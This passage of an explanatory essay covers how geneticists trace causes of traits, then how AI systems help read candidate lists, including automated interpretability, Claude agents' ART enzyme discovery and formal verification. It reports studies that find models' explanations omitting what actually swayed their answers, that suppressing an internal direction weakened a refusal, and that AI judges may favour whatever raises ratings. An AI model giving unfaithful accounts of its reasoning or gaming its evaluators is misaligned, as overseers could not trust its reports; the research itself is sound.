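The method has shown that at least one famous correlation is misleading. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and many doctors believed that HDL protected them. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant that raises HDL. The correlation implied that carriers would have about 13% fewer heart attacks, but they had about as many as everyone else. Several drugs that raise HDL have also failed to prevent heart attacks.

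The method rests on three assumptions, and each can fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The variant affects the protein | The effect is so weak that chance dominates the estimate |
| The variant and diabetes have no common cause | Ancestry influences both, or the parents' variants also shape the child's home |
| The variant affects diabetes only through the protein | The variant also raises weight, or people usually inherit it with a neighbour that does |

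Researchers can test the first assumption directly, but the others only in part. For example, they can compare ten variants from different parts of the genome. If all ten give the same estimate of the protein's effect on diabetes, it is unlikely that each has a separate side effect of just the right size to produce that estimate. But if all ten raise the protein's level by raising weight, their estimates will match and all be misleading.

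Family data deal with the second problem. *Identifying Causal Genotype–Phenotype Relationships for Population‐Sampled Parent–Child Trios* defines the causal effect of one version of a variant as how much a child's trait would differ, on average, if a parent transmitted that version rather than another. Parents transmit one version or the other almost at random, so neither ancestry nor upbringing can confound the comparison. But a parent transmits the variant as part of a long stretch of DNA, so a neighbouring variant might be the real cause. A variant also acts from conception, so a drug that a patient starts taking at 60 may have a smaller effect.

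### Do nearly all genes matter?

In 2017 Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed an explanation for the enormous number of signals, which they called the omnigenic model. On this view, a fairly small number of core genes affect a trait directly. Genes also regulate one another in dense networks, so almost any gene active in the relevant cells slightly affects a core gene. There are so many of these peripheral genes that together they account for most of the trait's heritability.

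*Regulatory network topology and the genetic architecture of gene expression* contains a formula for how small effects can add up. Suppose variants near a gene contribute 1 unit of variance to its activity, and ten regulators also affect it, each with a strength of 0.3 and a variance of 1. If the regulators vary independently, they add 10 × 0.3², or 0.9 units, which is 47% of the total. If they all push the gene's activity in the same direction and each pair has a covariance of 0.5, they add 4.95 units, or 83%. The effects of regulators that push in opposite directions can cancel out.

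Some of the evidence fits the omnigenic model well. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* reports that even blood urate level, a far simpler trait than height or diabetes, depends on a very large number of variants. *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence*, from September 2026, calls the model well supported.

Critics have objected mainly to the idea of core genes. Naomi Wray and colleagues replied in 2018 that common diseases are more complex than the model implies. *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* summarises the criticism that the model oversimplifies complex traits and that researchers should not look only for core genes. Diabetes, for example, depends on body fat, blood lipids and the cells that make insulin, and a gene central to one of these may be peripheral to another.

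The height study counts against the most extreme version, in which every part of the genome contributes. Nearly all the influence of common variants came from 21% of the genome, while a matched set of random regions covering a similar share accounted for only about 27% of that influence. But the 21% consists of 7,209 separate segments, enough to involve thousands of genes.

If the model is even roughly right, a complete list of causes would be true but not very helpful. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* raises the question of what it means to call one variant causal when its effect is so small. A useful explanation would have to describe the few processes through which thousands of genes act.

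### From gene to programme to trait

Researchers from Pritchard's group and others have recently built such an explanation for red blood cells. Before their study, geneticists knew that many variants were associated with disease, but "we just don't understand why," its first author, Mineto Ota, says in Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease*.

Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, studied the average amount of haemoglobin in a person's red blood cells. An association study had found 634 independent signals for this trait. The researchers reduced the problem as follows:

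1. In DNA data from 454,787 people, find those with a broken copy of each gene, and estimate how far their haemoglobin differs from other people's. Call this effect γ.
2. Take the results of an earlier experiment by Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, which silenced every active gene, one per cell, in leukaemia cells that resemble the precursors of red blood cells.
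3. Sort the genes into 60 programmes, which are groups whose activity rises and falls together. Calculate how silencing each gene changes each programme, and call this effect β.
4. Look for programmes whose β values predict γ across thousands of genes. For example, if silencing a gene reduces haemoglobin production in the laboratory, people with a broken copy should have less haemoglobin.

The resulting diagram is small enough to read. Genes affect the amount of haemoglobin mainly through haemoglobin production, cell division, and autophagy, in which a cell breaks down its own parts. The diagram correctly predicted whether a gene raises or lowers haemoglobin for 43 of 59 important genes, while guessing would get about 30 right.

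It also helps to explain individual genes. People with a broken copy of SUPT5H have unusually little haemoglobin in their red blood cells. In the experiment, SUPT5H increased haemoglobin production and slowed cell division and autophagy, and all three effects raise the amount of haemoglobin in red blood cells. A biologist who understands this can predict what will happen if the gene stops working, without consulting the 634 signals.

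Someone who reads only the groups' names can still draw the wrong conclusion. Genes that regulate the autophagy programme had a clear effect on haemoglobin, but the genes in the programme had no effect on average. Ota and colleagues suggest that the programme's activity only reflects how much autophagy is occurring. A drug that targets a typical gene in the programme might therefore not change haemoglobin.

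The last step of the diagram, from programme to haemoglobin, is the least certain. Experimenters silenced the genes, and inheritance came close to randomising the broken copies, but nobody changed a whole programme in a person and measured the haemoglobin. Ota and colleagues inferred that link from the match between β and γ. They also did not try to map every connection between individual genes, which they consider extremely difficult or even impossible with current data. Part of the difficulty, as *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* explains, is that silencing a gene shows its total effect on another gene, including any effect through intermediate genes.

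### Tracing variants in immune cells

The leukaemia cells were useful for studying red blood cell traits but not traits such as the number of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell. In *Genome-scale perturb-seq in primary human CD4(+) T cells maps context-specific regulators*, Zhu, Dann and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments in T cells, the lymphocytes most involved in autoimmune disease. They silenced nearly 12,800 genes and analysed 22 million cells. Gladstone Institutes reports that the genes' connections differed greatly between resting cells and cells responding to an infection, so even a single type of cell may need more than one diagram.

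Moonen, Claringbould and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function*, started instead from 4,724 variants associated with 14 immune diseases. They silenced the stretches of DNA around these variants, and some other stretches, to see which genes changed in activity. Of 1,032 stretches, 85 met their strictest test for controlling a gene from a distance, and these affected 89 genes. The researchers then silenced those 89 genes. Silencing 41 of them changed the activity of other genes, 815 in all, and including the genes downstream of these brought the total to 4,356, or 56% of all the genes tested.

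This fits the omnigenic picture of a densely connected network, but a network that reaches over half the genes after two steps explains very little by itself. The individual paths are more informative. One stretch of DNA associated with Crohn's disease lies inside the gene PDE4A. Silencing it had no effect on PDE4A but reduced the activity of TYK2, a gene 56,000 letters away that helps control inflammation. Doctors already treat psoriasis with a drug that blocks TYK2. Anyone who assumed that this stretch of DNA acts on the gene around it would have studied the wrong gene.

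Moonen and colleagues silenced whole stretches of DNA rather than changing single letters. Their experiment therefore shows that the stretch controls TYK2, but not that the disease-associated variant changes how it does so.

### What AlphaGenome adds

Laboratories cannot test every variant in every type of cell, so researchers also use models to predict the results. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that takes DNA as input, whereas Geneformer and scGPT take gene activity. Given a million letters of DNA, AlphaGenome predicts 5,930 sets of laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene is in a particular tissue. To predict a variant's effect, a researcher runs the model with and without the variant and compares the results, which takes less than a second. AlphaGenome matched or beat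 the best alternatives on 25 of 26 tests of such predictions.

A researcher can also change each letter in turn to find which ones the model relies on. Avsec and colleagues did this for a mutation that causes leukaemia by activating the gene TAL1. The model's prediction depended on a new binding site for the protein MYB, which laboratory work had already identified as the mechanism.

AlphaGenome's results for ordinary traits are more modest. Avsec and colleagues applied the model to 18,537 credible sets from association studies. They used only predictions strong enough to get the direction right about 80% of the time on known variants. For 49% of the sets, the model predicted whether at least one variant raises or lowers the activity of a plausible gene. That variant may not be the causal one, and the figure fell to 11% when the researchers weighted the predictions by the fine-mapping probabilities.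 The model is much better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. For 17,675 known variants, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects, but only 0.10 when the researchers ignored direction.

AlphaGenome predicts what a variant does inside a cell, not what it does to a person's height or health. It also has difficulty with DNA that controls a gene from more than 100,000 letters away. Running it on all 12,111 height signals would produce about 72 million comparisons, again too many for a person to read. AlphaGenome is most useful after fine-mapping has reduced a region to a few variants, as in the ankylosing spondylitis study, where researchers ran it on only five.

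### What twenty years have achieved

Geneticists understand traits best at the broadest level. They know nearly all the regions where common variants affect height, and which general kinds of gene are involved. They usually do not know which variant in a region is responsible or which gene it affects. For immune diseases, Moonen and colleagues write that researchers had traced only a handful of regions to a causal variant, its target gene and the relevant type of cell. The red blood cell diagram shows that people can understand how thousands of genes affect a trait, but that trait is unusually simple and suitable cells were available.

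A drug company can benefit from knowing that a gene affects a disease, even if it doesn't understand every step between them. *Mapping the functional impact of non-coding regulatory elements in primary T cells* cites evidence that drugs are at least twice as likely to succeed if human genetics supports their targets.

This progress depended on several advantages that few other fields have. DNA is fixed at conception, so researchers know the direction of cause before they start. Inheritance randomises variants within families. A variant correlates mainly with its neighbours, whereas income correlates with diet, sleep, education and almost everything else in the health study. Every laboratory can measure the same variants, so Yengo and colleagues could combine 281 studies. Biologists can also silence thousands of genes in a single experiment.

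The health study has some of these advantages for its blood proteins. Variants in or near the gene for a protein often change its level fairly directly, so Mendelian randomisation could remove many false candidates, and experiments on cells could test some of the rest. Income and hours of sleep are much harder to test, because the variants that correlate with them are scattered across the genome and probably act in many ways. Researchers also cannot study a change in income in cultured cells.

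## Practice: letting AI systems read the candidates for people

Geneticists needed about twenty years to explain a small part of their lists of candidates. Researchers increasingly use AI to read such lists. One system finds the patterns, language models name, group and rank them and test some of them, and people then read a summary.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea back to Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses as statements in logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments, and updated the probability of each hypothesis. Anyone who knew the notation could read the hypotheses. More recent systems work largely in ordinary language. In Co-Scientist, several AI agents generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. King expects such systems to make science faster and cheaper,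 but warns that they could "automate error".

In the health study, a language model might label each of the million pairs, merge them into fifty groups, and write a page about each group. A person could read the fifty pages in an afternoon. But the pages would be worth reading only if the labels were right and the omitted pairs were unimportant, and the reader couldn't easily check either.

### Describing features automatically

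Researchers have developed this arrangement furthest for the internal features of neural networks, where labels are easy to check. In automated interpretability, a language model writes a label describing what activates a feature, then uses the label to predict which new passages will activate it. Software scores the predictions against the network's real activity, and the language model revises the label based on its mistakes.

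Suppose a feature is active in 5 of 10 new passages. Using the description, a language model picks 6 passages, 4 of them correctly, so it makes 2 false alarms and misses 1 passage. A common score, F1, is:

F1 = 2 × correct picks ÷ (2 × correct picks + false alarms + misses)

Here it is 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73, and a perfect description would score 1.

In 2023, a team at OpenAI used an early version of this method to have GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) added an agent that chooses which features to explain. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, the agent compares the network's activity on Spanish and other texts. It uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit false discoveries and drops features with small differences. A language model then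 screens the candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them.

Another agent writes competing descriptions of a feature. For each description, it makes up 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then scores the description in seven ways. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the first description of each feature with up to four revisions.

| Model that wrote the descriptions | Features | A revision ranked best | Expected if all five were equally good |
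|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% | 80% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% | 80% |

These results are weak evidence that revising helps, though Marin-Llobet and Ferrando interpret them as a consistent improvement. With four revisions and one first draft to choose from, a random choice would favour a revision 80% of the time. GPT-4o mini's first drafts also came top more often than its average revision.

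Individual cases are more convincing. The first description of one feature was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the revisions corrected this to informal French. For another feature, the agent could not choose between computer code and scientific writing, so it reported both. The agents also found a direction in the network linked to questions about explosives. Suppressing it weakened the model's refusal of one dangerous request but not of an unrelated one, so there is evidence of what the direction does as well as what activates it.

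### When a good score means little

A description of a feature can be accurate and still miss what matters about it. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein shapes, in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. They argue that researchers routinely confuse three questions: whether the examples that activate a feature have anything in common, whether anyone can describe what they share, and whether the description predicts anything new.

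To test whether a feature's examples had something in common, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick the odd one out of five stretches of protein, four that activated the feature and one that did not. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. A feature passed if Claude was right at least half the time, and 17 of 141 features did. But a simple rule that considered only the highlighted amino acids was right in 36.3% of all trials, compared with 34.3% for Claude, and 16 of the 17 features also passed when the rule replaced Claude. Claude apparently relied mostly on repeated amino acids, so passing the test showed little about a feature's biological role.

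Jedryszek and Crook then had Claude describe the features separately, and compared the descriptions with databases of known proteins. All 17 descriptions named the right amino acid. Sixteen also made a testable claim about its context, such as that it binds zinc, and the databases supported 11 of these claims. Another feature failed the odd-one-out test, scoring 42%, but its description as a zinc-binding feature was correct. So passing or failing the test did not show whether a feature's description was fully correct.

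The results also depended on how much Claude could write. On 20 features with known meanings, increasing the limit on its answers from 16 to 512 tokens raised its accuracy from 17% to 97%. Someone using only the shorter limit might have concluded that the features were meaningless. Jedryszek and Crook did not switch any features off, so it is still unknown whether Boltz-1 uses them to predict shapes.

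### Hypotheses in plain language

Researchers can also use features to study the data directly. In 2025 Rajiv Movva and colleagues published HypotheSAEs, a method for collections of texts with a recorded outcome, such as headlines and the number of clicks each received. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

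1. Convert each text into a list of numbers, and use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the list as a few active features.
2. Use a statistical model to select the features that best predict the outcome. One option is LASSO, which gives most variables a weight of zero.
3. Show a language model texts that strongly activate a selected feature and texts that do not, and ask it to describe the difference.

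The result might be a hypothesis such as "headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more clicks". *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, points out that researchers can then label the data for the concept directly. They can mark which new headlines mention surprise and count the clicks, without using the autoencoder again. This makes the hypothesis much easier to check than a numbered feature.

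On artificial data with known answers, HypotheSAEs scored at least 0.06 higher on F1 than other methods. On real data, it produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses. This is good evidence that the method finds predictive patterns, but they are still correlations. Headlines about surprise might also mention celebrities more often, and the celebrities might attract the clicks. A publisher could test this by randomly showing readers one of two versions of a headline that differ only in whether they mention surprise.

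*Conditional Hypothesis Generation* adapts the second step to account for other variables that the researcher specifies, such as each headline's topic. This can remove only confounders that someone has recorded. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) generates many hypotheses and uses statistical tests designed for large numbers of them, because a method that writes hundreds of plausible sentences will include some that fit only by luck.

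Plain-language patterns can be useful even if nobody knows their causes. *Position* cites a study of the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. The study found that raters often preferred toxic responses. A developer can remove such ratings without knowing why people gave them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used similar methods to compare chatbots. One hypothesis was that Grok-4 asks users for more context, and the measured difference from GPT-5 was 45.6 points.

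### Nineteen reports from a DNA database

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a large-scale example of the whole arrangement from September 2026, in which the company's Claude models searched DNA data "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents looked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, and another reviewed it.

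| What the agents handled | Number |
|---|---|
| Protein clusters in the database | 1.9 billion |
| Enzyme clusters recovered | about 200,000 |
| Candidate partner families scored | 3,564 |
| Reports for people to review | 19 |

The agents used 215.6 million tokens. At that rate, they could use 2,000 tokens on each of the million pairs in the health study and finish in a little over eight days. A person who spent a minute on each pair would take eight years.

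An agent made the main discovery during a side investigation. It was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noted that some of the sequence visibly repeated. Before reporting this, the agent worked out how many repeats there were, checked whether they matched any known system, and looked for earlier publications about them. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene, and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. The row resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system adapted for gene editing, but ART lacks the other genes normally found with CRISPR. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026) notes that the enzyme itself was already known.

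Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the row produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on one virus, these made up to 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues suggest in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the RNAs direct the enzyme. This is a how-possibly explanation. When the discovery was announced, the team had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it worked on these RNAs, and nobody knew what the system was for.

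People could therefore understand why the agent reported ART without understanding ART. Anyone can count the repeats in the sequence, but that doesn't show how the repeats benefit the virus.

The announcement also led to a dispute about who found the system first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen specialist said the new finding matched research his team had been giving to Claude. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the researchers say they had studied the same structures since 2022.

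*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

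If two groups found ART separately, that is further evidence that the structure is real. The dispute matters more for judging what agents can discover without help. A session log records what the agents did after receiving their instructions, but it cannot by itself show where the people who wrote those instructions got their ideas.

Nineteen reports are easy to read, but they don't cover what the agents overlooked. In the health study, researchers could look for overlooked pairs by reading a random sample of the discards. If they read 300 and found nothing important, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the discards were important. Out of a million discards, that could still be up to 10,000 important pairs. To lower that limit to 100, they would have to read about 30,000 pairs, which would take 500 hours at a minute each.

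### Is the stated reason the real one?

A fluent explanation of a candidate may be unrelated to why the system selected it. The blood protein in the health study is on the list because its p-value was below the cut-off. If someone asks a language model to explain the pair, it might write that the protein causes inflammation, which damages the pancreas. That may be true, but the idea would come from papers in its training data and would have played no part in the selection. The risk of being misled is greater if a language model also made the selection, because there is no simple rule to check its explanation against.

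In experiments, language models often explain their answers without mentioning what influenced them. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the answer was always A. The models often switched to A, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases in which the hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

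Later in 2025, Jack Lindsey tested whether models can report on their own internal activity. Lindsey inserted the pattern for a known concept into Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed anything. Under the best conditions, it identified the concept about 20% of the time. So models can sometimes describe what happens inside them, but this one did so unreliably. All these results are from older models, and newer ones may do better, but the results still make it unwise to accept a model's explanation without a separate test.

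The ART search had such a test. Yoon and colleagues attribute the agent's recognition of the repeats to particular internal signals in the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This supports the agent's account that it had seen a pattern. Researchers could also scramble the repeats in a copy of the sequence and see whether the agent still reports the pattern.

Including decoys among the candidates is a useful way to test a language model's explanations. In 2024 Trey Ideker's group at the University of California San Diego asked language models to name the shared function of groups of genes and state their confidence. GPT-4's names were similar to the accepted ones for 73% of known groups. It correctly reported zero confidence for 87% of random groups, but four other models reported confidence for random groups. The health study's researchers could likewise mix 1,000 unselected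 pairs into the list. If a language model explained these as convincingly as the selected pairs, its explanations would not be evidence that any pair is causal.

Using another language model as the judge does not remove the problem. Claude largely tracked amino acids in the protein study, and AI judges in the circuit-teaching trial preferred explanations that did not help people. A system that keeps the explanations a judge rates highest may select for whatever raises its ratings.

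### Checking without understanding

Some researchers think that people do not need to understand a model if a machine can prove that it behaves acceptably. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and has directed a programme on this approach at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, favours checking the whole network against a formal specification, a precise statement of what the network must do. An AI system may write a proof that no person could follow, but people would need only to agree with the specification and trust the short program that checks the proof.

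A proof can cover more cases than anyone could test. Suppose a small network calculates a patient's risk from two measurements, x and y, which both lie between 0 and 1:

h = max(0, x − 2y)

risk = 0.05 + 0.3h

The value of x − 2y ranges from −2 to 1, so h lies between 0 and 1 and the risk between 5% and 35%. This short calculation covers every possible patient, including those with combinations of measurements nobody has seen.

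But such limits become loose in larger networks. If one neuron calculates max(0, x − y) and another calculates max(0, y − x), and each can reach 1, adding their maximums gives a limit of 2 for their sum. The sum never exceeds 1, though, because the two neurons can never both be active. A deep network can compound thousands of such overestimates until the limit is useless, and exact methods can take too long to be practical.

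The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, is looking for explanations that are less strict than proofs and that a machine can use to predict a network's behaviour, even if they are far too long for a person to read. The method first estimates the behaviour by assuming that quantities are independent, then corrects the estimate when there is a connection between them in the explanation.

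For example, if two smoke alarms each fail on 1% of evenings, the first estimate is that both fail on one evening in 10,000. Adding to the explanation that they share a fuse, which blows on 0.5% of evenings, raises the estimate to about one evening in 200. The first estimate was reasonable but wrong, and a later argument could change the second one too, which can't happen to a valid proof.

The Center hopes to use such explanations to detect when a network gives a normal-looking answer for an unusual reason. In the health study, this might catch a high predicted risk that looked ordinary but resulted from a faulty blood test. The user would not have to read the explanation.

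Understanding may still be necessary when machines do the checking. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for networks that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked, and more faithful understanding led to minimums closer to the network's actual accuracy. These networks were tiny, but the result suggests that interpretability could help machine checkers as well as people.

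### Who checks the specification?

A correct proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. Suppose the specification is to find the plan that produces the fewest new diagnoses of diabetes next year. Closing the clinics that test for diabetes would satisfy it. A person has to notice that the goal should have been fewer people with the disease, because the proof checker cannot.

Claims about causes also require a model of the world. "Lowering this protein prevents diabetes" is a statement about patients, so a proof about a network isn't enough to establish it. If the world model leaves out obesity, a program might correctly prove that lowering the protein prevents diabetes in that model, even though lowering it would do nothing for real patients.

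Dalrymple argues that people should understand the world model even if they do not understand the system that acts on it. They could keep the part of an AI system's knowledge that they can follow and discard the rest. He expects this to work for models of the world but not for strategies. For example, the rules of Go are short enough for anyone to learn, but nobody fully understands how the best programs choose their moves.

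Letting AI systems read the candidates would reduce what people have to read, but a readable world model of the health study might omit interactions that cause diabetes in some patients. People would have to use evidence from outside the model to decide which omissions are acceptable.

The approach is most promising when people can state and test the goal without knowing the mechanism. For example, chemists can judge whether "kills the bacterium without harming human cells" is a sensible goal for an antibiotic and test a compound against it in the laboratory. "Find the causes of diabetes" is much harder to specify, because someone has to decide which interventions count in which patients, and which unrecorded factors the world model must include.
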